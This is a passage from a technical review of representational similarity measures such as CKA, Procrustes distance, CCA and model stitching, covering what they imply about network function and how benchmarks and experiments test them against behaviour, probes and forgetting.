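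This guarantee does not cover raw CKA. The two networks with different numbers of copies have the same distinct units, and a linear map takes one representation to the other, but their CKA can approach zero. *Contravariance Theory*'s own result shows that the choice between CKA and linear regression can matter a great deal, although the paper concludes that the field should worry less about finding the right metric. It proposes a corrected CKA that drops redundant units, counts each remaining unit once and scales them all to the same length. This would give our rescaled network a score of 1, but it requires knowing which units are redundant.

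In transformers, the unit-by-unit result applies inside the MLPs, and a similar result applies to attention heads. The unit-by-unit result doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, which we would expect if the stream can rotate freely.

Theiss and colleagues object that people usually train larger networks on harder tasks, so the set of solutions need not shrink as difficulty grows. *Contravariance Theory* responds that larger models keep getting better, which suggests that they use their extra units. This evidence is indirect, because m counts the units that the task requires, and a network may use many more. Measuring how far a layer can be narrowed before performance falls, as the paper suggests, would help settle this. Both sides still agree that a function can determine a core set of features while leaving open how much each one contributes to a raw score.

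### When outputs are only nearly equal

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) asks whether networks with nearly equal outputs must have similar representations. It studies the last hidden layer of models that compute each label's score as the inner product of the activation and a vector for that label. Most language models and many image classifiers do this.

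If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map takes one last layer to the other. CKA can still be low, because it isn't invariant to every invertible linear map. If the probabilities are only close in KL divergence, the linear relation can fail. To show this, the researchers place the inputs in clusters, one around each label's vector, then rearrange the clusters and move the label vectors with them. As the label vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the same label, so the divergence between them approaches zero. But the clusters have different neighbours in the two models, and no linear map can undo the rearrangement.

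A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small enough average distance between two models' logits implies a high mean CCA. The KL divergence controls the logit distance only if every label has a probability of at least some τ in both models:

(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ · KL

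For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. It is therefore almost uninformative for two models whose predictions agree only to ordinary precision. In image experiments where student models learned to imitate a teacher, students trained to match the teacher's logits did better than students trained to minimise the KL divergence at preserving the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher.

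### What a high CKA says about linear read-outs

Linear read-outs, which predict some property of the inputs from a weighted sum of units, are a natural starting point for asking whether similar representations imply the same function. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how well the read-outs from two representations agree, averaged over many random tasks.

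Let z be a task, meaning a list of one target value for each of the n inputs, and let X and Y be centred. The read-out weights w for X maximise

zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards predictions that follow the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The best weights are Xᵀz/(nb), so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz. The predictions from Y are likewise proportional to YYᵀz. We measure agreement by the inner product of the two lists of predictions, which is proportional to

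zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz

If the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average of this expression over tasks is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of CKA. Dividing this average by the geometric mean of the two representations' average agreement with themselves gives CKA. Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives mean squared CCA, so the two indices differ only in this penalty.

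Average agreement over random tasks can be high even when agreement on a particular task is zero. For example, [3a, b] and [3a, c] have a CKA of 0.988 but zero agreement on the task b. Harvey and colleagues show that, among all tasks of equal length, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the average of K_XK_Y and K_YK_X, where K_X and K_Y are the Gram matrices up to a constant factor.

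The random tasks are also unlike most real ones because they give unrelated target values to two nearly identical photographs, which would usually share the same useful label. When we know which task matters, we can replace z in the formula with that task's labels and measure agreement on it alone.

Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between read-outs. A small average difference between read-outs guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the Gram matrices differ in few dimensions. If we scale both Gram matrices to a trace of 1, squared Procrustes distance ranges from 0 to 2. When the average squared difference between read-outs is 0.01, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.14 if the matrices differ in about two dimensions, and at most 1 if they differ in about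 a hundred.

Like probes, these read-outs show what information is present, not what the network's own later layers use. A construction from Theiss and colleagues makes this gap as wide as possible. Take two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, A and B, that compute different functions. Copy B's hidden units into A, give the copies outgoing weights of zero, and multiply their activations by s. A still computes its original function. If A and B have equally many units, all uncorrelated and with equal variance, the CKA between the enlarged A and B is

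s² / √(1 + s⁴)

The score is 0.71 for s = 1, 0.97 for s = 2 and 0.99 for s = 3. A high score correctly indicates that we could read B's output from A's hidden layer, but A never uses that information.

### A definition under which similarity does imply function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. This definition of similarity is strict enough to imply functional similarity for every task whose correct answer depends only on the input.

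Two networks can be functionally similar on a task without having similar representations. For example, two networks that tell cats from dogs might both keep everything relevant to that distinction, while only one also keeps the colour of the background.

Information can be present in a form that a simple decoder can't use, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a version relative to a chosen family of maps, such as linear ones. Two representations are then similar if a map in the family converts each into the other without loss. If a read-out in the family solves a task from the first representation, we can solve the same task from the second by converting it into the first and applying that read-out. This works for every task, provided that combining two maps from the family gives another map in the family. Similarity depends on which family we choose, and our rescaled ReLU layer is equivalent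 to the original under linear maps but not under rotations.

Functional similarity here still refers to the best possible read-outs. Almudévar and Ortega say that it doesn't require the networks' actual predictions to match. Their result therefore supports the claim that two representations could serve the same tasks, which is weaker than the claim that two networks behave alike.

### Why a CKA of 0.95 is not enough

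The proof also requires conversion without any loss. Almudévar and Ortega state in a footnote that "similarity" in the theory means perfect equivalence. For real networks they use a graded score, the share of variance that a fitted map explains in the worse of the two directions. CKA tracked this score closely across pairs of layers in simple MLPs (R² = 0.937), and they describe it as an empirical proxy. This overall fit doesn't limit how much CKA and the score can differ for a particular pair.

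A particular pair of representations can differ a lot even when their CKA is high. Suppose two representations share one feature of variance 44, and each also has 100 features of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other's. Their CKA is 0.95, yet the unrelated features hold 70% of the variance in each, and any of them could determine the label. Raising the variance of the shared feature to 141 brings CKA to 0.995, which many papers would round to 1.00, although the unrelated features still hold 41% of the variance.

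*Contravariance Theory* proves a limit on how bad this can get. Rewritten in terms of the effective dimension D, it says that after the best rotation and scaling, the unexplained share of the variance is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA)/D)

where r is the rank of the difference between the two centred Gram matrices after scaling them to the same size. On 1,000 inputs, r can be as large as 999. With D = 50, the bound at a CKA of 0.95 is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. At 0.999 it is 20%. To guarantee that at most 1% of the variance is unexplained, CKA would have to exceed 0.999997. This is a worst case, and most pairs will do better, but it shows why no ordinary score can replace a test on the task itself.

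Even 1% of the variance can determine the output if the later layers give it large weights. Conversely, CKA can change drastically while accuracy barely changes, as it did in the networks with optimised heatmaps.

### A score of exactly 1

If linear CKA is exactly 1, one representation is a rotated, scaled and shifted copy of the other on the tested inputs, so any linear probe for one has an exact counterpart for the other. *Contravariance Theory* notes that this doesn't follow for CKA with a nonlinear kernel.

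Two networks with a similarity score of 1 can still produce different outputs. Suppose two classifiers are identical except that the second has its final weights for "cat" and "dog" swapped. CKA and cosine are both exactly 1 at every layer before the output, yet the classifiers disagree on every image that either one labels as a cat or a dog. Braun and colleagues point out that a network can also learn a new function entirely through changes in later layers. To guarantee equal outputs, the next layer's weights must also match, after allowing for any rotation, scaling and shift between the two representations.

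Two activations with a cosine of 1 can still differ in length. In a classifier that reads its last hidden layer directly, without normalisation or a bias, doubling the activation doubles the logits. The top label stays the same, but with two labels and logits of 2 and 1, its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. When we compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, the activations at layer 20 can be equal even if fine-tuning changed the weights after layer 20.

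We can check the read-out with model stitching. The map between the networks should be fitted by matching their activations, because a map trained on the task could learn to correct a swapped label and hide the difference. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test must run in both directions. For example, a layer's activations can always be converted into those of the next layer, since the network itself does this, but the reverse fails if the next layer has discarded information. If both networks are available in full, it is simpler to compare their outputs on the same inputs, which requires no map.

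## Tests of similarity scores against behaviour

Outputs can also serve to test the similarity indices themselves. If an index tracks function, networks that it rates as further apart should differ more in what they do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, turned this idea into a procedure that later tests have built on:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or random starting weights.
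2. Choose a measure of function f, such as probe accuracy, and take the representation A with the highest f as the reference.
3. For every other representation B, compute the dissimilarity d(A, B) and the difference |f(A) − f(B)|.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

A rank correlation of 1 means that the index puts the representations in the same order as their differences in f.

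### Accuracy as the outside measure

A similarity index can miss changes that affect a network's function or react to changes that don't. Ding and colleagues tested for both failures on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 768 units. To test for missed changes, they deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the index gave a larger distance between the reduced and original layers than between two BERTs with different random starts.

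| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 80% accuracy on the intact layer compared with 50% for guessing. With CKA, the loss became detectable only when about 23 of the 768 components remained, which fits the heavy weight CKA gives to high-variance directions.

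PWCCA failed in the other way, placing layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. With CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. Procrustes gave the same ordering only when the layers compared within a network were four or five apart.

The full procedure gave these rank correlations:

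| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start and depth | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
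| Random start, image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The last four rows measure behaviour more directly, using the accuracy of whole models on inputs unlike their training data. HANS tests whether words shared by two sentences mislead a model that judges if one follows from the other. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across 100 models that differed only in their fine-tuning run. The indices partly predicted these differences using only representations of ordinary sentences. In the last three rows the models differed less in accuracy, and the indices predicted little or nothing.

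Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes because it was never far behind the best index. Its lead on the language tests was small, though, with average correlations of 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of function. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, if their errors fall on different inputs. This procedure would count them as functionally identical and would penalise an index that scored their representations as dissimilar.

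### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) added tests based on individual predictions and on how the models were trained. The benchmark has six tests and covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Every test uses the last hidden layer except the one that compares layers.

Two of the six tests compare models that differ only in their random seed. One correlates dissimilarity with the difference in accuracy, and the other with the difference in predictions for each input. Three more tests compare groups of models that were trained differently. In the first, some groups were trained on partly or fully random labels. In the second, the training data contained an artificial feature that reliably revealed the label for some groups but not for others. In the third, the groups were trained with different amounts of augmentation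 (altered copies of the training inputs). An index passes these three tests if it gives higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for a language model, BERT, on film reviews, and the second is for an image model, ResNet-18, on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity is a variant of neighbour overlap.

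| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06; 0.36 | −0.14; 0.21 | −0.23; 0.06 | 0.17; −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48; 0.30 | 0.40; 0.24 | 0.44; 0.12 | 0.54; 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59; 1.00 | 0.49; 0.72 | 0.48; 0.75 | 0.35; 1.00 |
| Give-away feature | 0.38; 1.00 | 0.43; 1.00 | 0.47; 1.00 | 0.64; 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61; 0.90 | 0.52; 0.71 | 0.61; 0.98 | 0.39; 0.79 |
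| Layer order | 0.96; 0.87 | 0.99; 0.55 | 0.96; 0.97 | 0.96; 0.55 |

The values in the first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other three are areas under the precision-recall curve, which equal 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. A random ranking would give an area equal to the proportion of pairs that are from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five models and 0.17 for five groups of five.

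No index was best overall. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best for images. CKA's first place for language is only relative to the other measures, as none of the 24 had a correlation above 0.56 with differences in BERT's predictions. For ResNet-18, no correlation was above 0.45. No measure scored above 0.64 at separating BERT models by their reliance on the give-away feature, although many separated the ResNet-18 models perfectly.

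Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of index. Procrustes scored 0.49 on BERT's random-label test when Klabunde and colleagues first scaled each representation to the same norm, and 0.86 when they didn't. Training on random labels had apparently changed the size of the activations, and scaling removes that difference.

The tests based on training groups assume that different training produces different representations. The researchers checked that the models behaved as intended on validation data, but they point out that two models with identical behaviour could still differ internally. The largest language model in the benchmark has only 1.7 billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for current models.

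### Stitching, and what a trained connector can hide

Model stitching is a more direct test of function. It joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small map called the connector. The score is usually the combined network's accuracy relative to that of the network that supplied the late layers.

There are two main ways to fit the connector. Task-loss matching trains it so that the combined network gives the right labels. Direct matching fits it by least squares to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the ones the receiving layers normally get.

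Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each layer was most similar to itself, then repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between networks.

| Method | Layer matched to itself, ResNet-18 | The same, transformer | Layers matched between networks, ResNet-18 | The same, transformer |
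| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |

With task-loss matching, a different layer often scored higher than the layer itself. These failures are less serious than they look, because many pairs of layers had nearly equal accuracy and small differences decided which ranked first. But a method that rates distant layers as equally compatible isn't informative. Between networks, PWCCA did no better than chance, which is one in eight blocks for the ResNets and one in twelve for the transformers.

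A trained connector can succeed even when the representations it joins don't really match. For example, it might join the last layer of one classifier to the second layer of another. The last layer's activations already form a cluster for each class, so the connector only has to map each cluster to an activation that the receiving layers label correctly, without preserving any other information about the images.

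To check whether stitching produces unusual activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish them from normal ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the outputs of connectors trained on task loss from normal activations, even though the stitched networks were very accurate. Direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever its accuracy was high. Task-loss matching is therefore better at showing incompatibility than at showing compatibility. If even a connector trained on the task fails, the late layers can't use those activations through a connector of that kind.

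The researchers also reran Ding and colleagues' two main tests with both architectures on three image datasets. The table gives the range of rank correlations with probe accuracy across the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Method | Deleted components | Depth and random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.63–0.90 | 0.86–0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78–0.95 | 0.42–0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.72–0.86 | about 0–0.99 |
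| Stitching, direct matching | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.98 |

These results weaken the recommendation of Procrustes. Direct matching was the most consistent, but it had an advantage because its score and the probe's are both accuracies on the same labels. When Balogh and Jelasity scored the same connectors by the remaining distance between activations, the range in the last column widened to about 0–0.98. Stitching also takes a lot of computation, since the layer-matching table alone required 22,880 connectors.

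### Stitching on inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Direct matching doesn't solve every problem with stitching. Smith and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks relying on different features can still stitch together well. Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 images to which a coloured pixel had been added that gave away the class. On images without the pixel, the network did only slightly better than guessing. They joined its early layers to the late layers of a normally trained network, and fitted and tested the connector on images with the pixel. When the join was in the deeper layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the normal one, whichever way they fitted the connector.

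In a second experiment, the connector learned to use the coloured pixels even though neither network had been trained on them. Stitching can therefore measure what the connector learns from the data as well as what the networks share.

They address this problem by fitting the connector on constructed images, each of which produces nearly the same response in the first network as a real image. They train the connector to reproduce the second network's response to each constructed image x′, then test it on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same details, the second network responds to x′ much as it would to the original, and the connector also works on ordinary images. If the second network relies on something that the first ignores, it responds differently to x′ than to the original, and the connector learns a conversion that fails on ordinary images.

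With this change, agreement between the pixel-trained network and the normal one fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their random initialisation remained much more compatible. The connectors also made far less use of pixels that neither network had seen. Adversarially trained networks were less compatible with ordinary ones than standard stitching suggests.

Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared their method with CKA on constructed images. Both methods found differences that had not shown up on ordinary images, but their scores sometimes differed widely. We can't say which score was right, because there is no independent measure of how much two networks rely on the same features. The researchers acknowledge this and judge the methods by whether the results fit reasonable expectations. One version of their method failed a basic check because it couldn't reliably reconnect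 a large vision transformer to itself.

### The same scores with a different division of labour

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (ICML 2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues changed how the units of a network divide a task and tested whether the similarity indices reflected the change. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with an extra loss on a layer of 800 units. The loss made the responses of units that preferred the same digit more alike, so that more units became specialised. They trained 20 networks with this loss and 20 without, and compared both groups with ordinary networks.

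| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra loss | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| Procrustes with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Overlap between the units that matter for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

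On all three indices, the specialised networks were as similar to ordinary ones as ordinary ones were to each other. The overlap figure comes from a gradient-based estimate of how much each unit contributes to each answer. The weights had also changed, with stronger links between units that responded most to the same digit.

The internal difference is clear, but these indices can't be expected to detect it, because all three are invariant to rotation and so ignore how a representation is spread over individual units. The evidence for a difference in behaviour is much weaker. Blur made a significant difference only when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the heavier levels, and not at any single level from 2 to 6. On clean digits, accuracy was 98.6% without the extra loss and 98.3% with it.

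They also note that the loss changed several things at once, including how selective the units were and how they connected to each other, so the experiment can't show which change caused the small drop in robustness. With a loss five times as strong, CKA fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, so the indices react once the change is large enough to affect the overall geometry.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

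Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, so similarity scores can also be tested against how much a model forgets. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning changed language models' representations much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and the supervised models forgot more. This suggests a link between representational change and forgetting, but the experiments compared only two training methods.

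Their main test of what predicts forgetting used a much smaller network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions solved the new task equally well. Over many runs with different training methods and settings, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor:

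| Change between the original and the fine-tuned network | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
| --- | --- |
| KL divergence of outputs, from original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Distance between weights | 0.34–0.58 |

Output divergence measured on the new task predicted forgetting without any data from the old task. The same amount of change in the activations came with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method, but forgetting followed a single curve across all the methods when plotted against output divergence.

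A further experiment supports a causal link between KL divergence and forgetting. The researchers worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the language model Qwen 2.5 3B, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers didn't test CKA or CKNNA as predictors, and raw distances between activations might predict forgetting less well than a similarity index would.

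*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that, among fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, those with a lower final-layer CKA with the original model had a lower loss in further training (correlation −0.38) but predicted held-out text less well (0.35). A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, so CKA is a weak predictor here of how a particular model will perform.

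CKA can also suggest where fine-tuning acted. *ParaBridge* (2026) fine-tuned a speech model to respond to how something is said as well as to the words. CKA between the original and the fine-tuned model stayed above 0.998 up to level 46 of 48, and clear differences appeared only in the last two levels. Patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the original changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.0011 at the levels tested from 6 to 42, and by 1.10 at level 47.

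The two checks agree, and patching would also reveal the effect of a shift common to all inputs, which CKA does not measure. But the patch used activations averaged over tokens, and averaging alone can change a model's output. Patching the original model's own averaged activations back into it would show how much of the 1.10 comes from averaging.

We can't expect such agreement in general. Drift and patching identified different layers in the typo experiments described earlier, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats representational change and causal importance as separate questions. Across its four models and all tasks, CKA showed the largest changes in the later layers. To study causal importance, the researchers used a form of patching to find components that two tasks share. They then froze those components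 during fine-tuning on one task and measured the effect on the other.

### Similarity and behaviour across language models

Usama and Chang also tested whether models in which system prompts changed more layers, as measured by CKA, varied more in the wording of their answers. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation was 0.76. It was still 0.65 after they excluded prompts that dictated a format, which change the wording almost by definition.

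This is one of the stronger links between CKA and behaviour in language models, but it holds between models. It doesn't show that the prompts with the largest effect on a model's CKA also change its answers most. Varied wording also doesn't imply varied content, since two answers can share few phrases and mean the same thing. Procrustes would have worked equally well, because its correlation with CKA in this study was 0.99. This agreement may be specific to comparisons of one model with itself, since the two indices behaved quite differently in the tests above.

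*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the CKA between two language models to how they behave when they interact. The trends were consistent across four variants of CKA and two ways of combining the scores from different layers, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of one formula. A common cause could still explain them. For example, two models from the same developer may have similar training data, which could make both their representations and their behaviour more alike.

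*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that language models can have similar representations and still reason differently. It computes CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 models at the last token of each problem, and groups the problems by how many of the models solved them. Comparing CKA on easy and hard problems is useful because a single average could hide a difference between them. But CKA at the last token measures similarity only before the models start to answer, and much of the reasoning may come afterwards.

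### Which check answers which question

The functional checks used in these studies measure different things, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Question | Check | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do two networks behave alike on these inputs? | Output divergence | Doesn't locate the difference inside the network |
| Does a layer contain a particular property in a simple form? | Probe | The network may not use the property |
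| Does a difference at this layer change the output? | Activation patching | Can create activations that never occur normally |
| Can one network's late layers use another's early activations? | Stitching with direct matching | Penalises differences that the late layers ignore |
| Do two networks rely on the same features? | Stitching on constructed images | The images are unlike normal inputs |

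Output divergence should usually be measured first, because whether two networks do the same thing depends on their outputs. Yunis reached the same conclusion after training language models whose CKA fell without any useful change in their predictions. For classifiers, the share of inputs that the two networks label differently is easy to interpret. For language models, the KL divergence between next-token distributions also picks up changes in confidence, but measuring it on a single token can miss differences that build up over a long answer. It then makes sense to compare whole answers too, preferably by whether they are correct or mean the same thing.

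Probes are better for testing narrower claims, such as the claim that fine-tuning has removed information about a speaker's accent from some layer. This test needs a new probe trained on the fine-tuned activations, because one trained before fine-tuning can fail merely because the information is now encoded differently. Even if the new probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form the probe can't detect.

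Patching suits comparisons between two runs of one model, or between a model and its fine-tuned version, because the coordinates usually still correspond. Between separately trained models they don't, so we first have to convert the activations with a connector. This turns the experiment into stitching, and the connector becomes part of what we are testing. Fitting the connector once by direct matching and once on the task helps to interpret a failure. If only the connector fitted on the task works, the late layers can produce the right answers from those activations, but perhaps not in the way they normally do.
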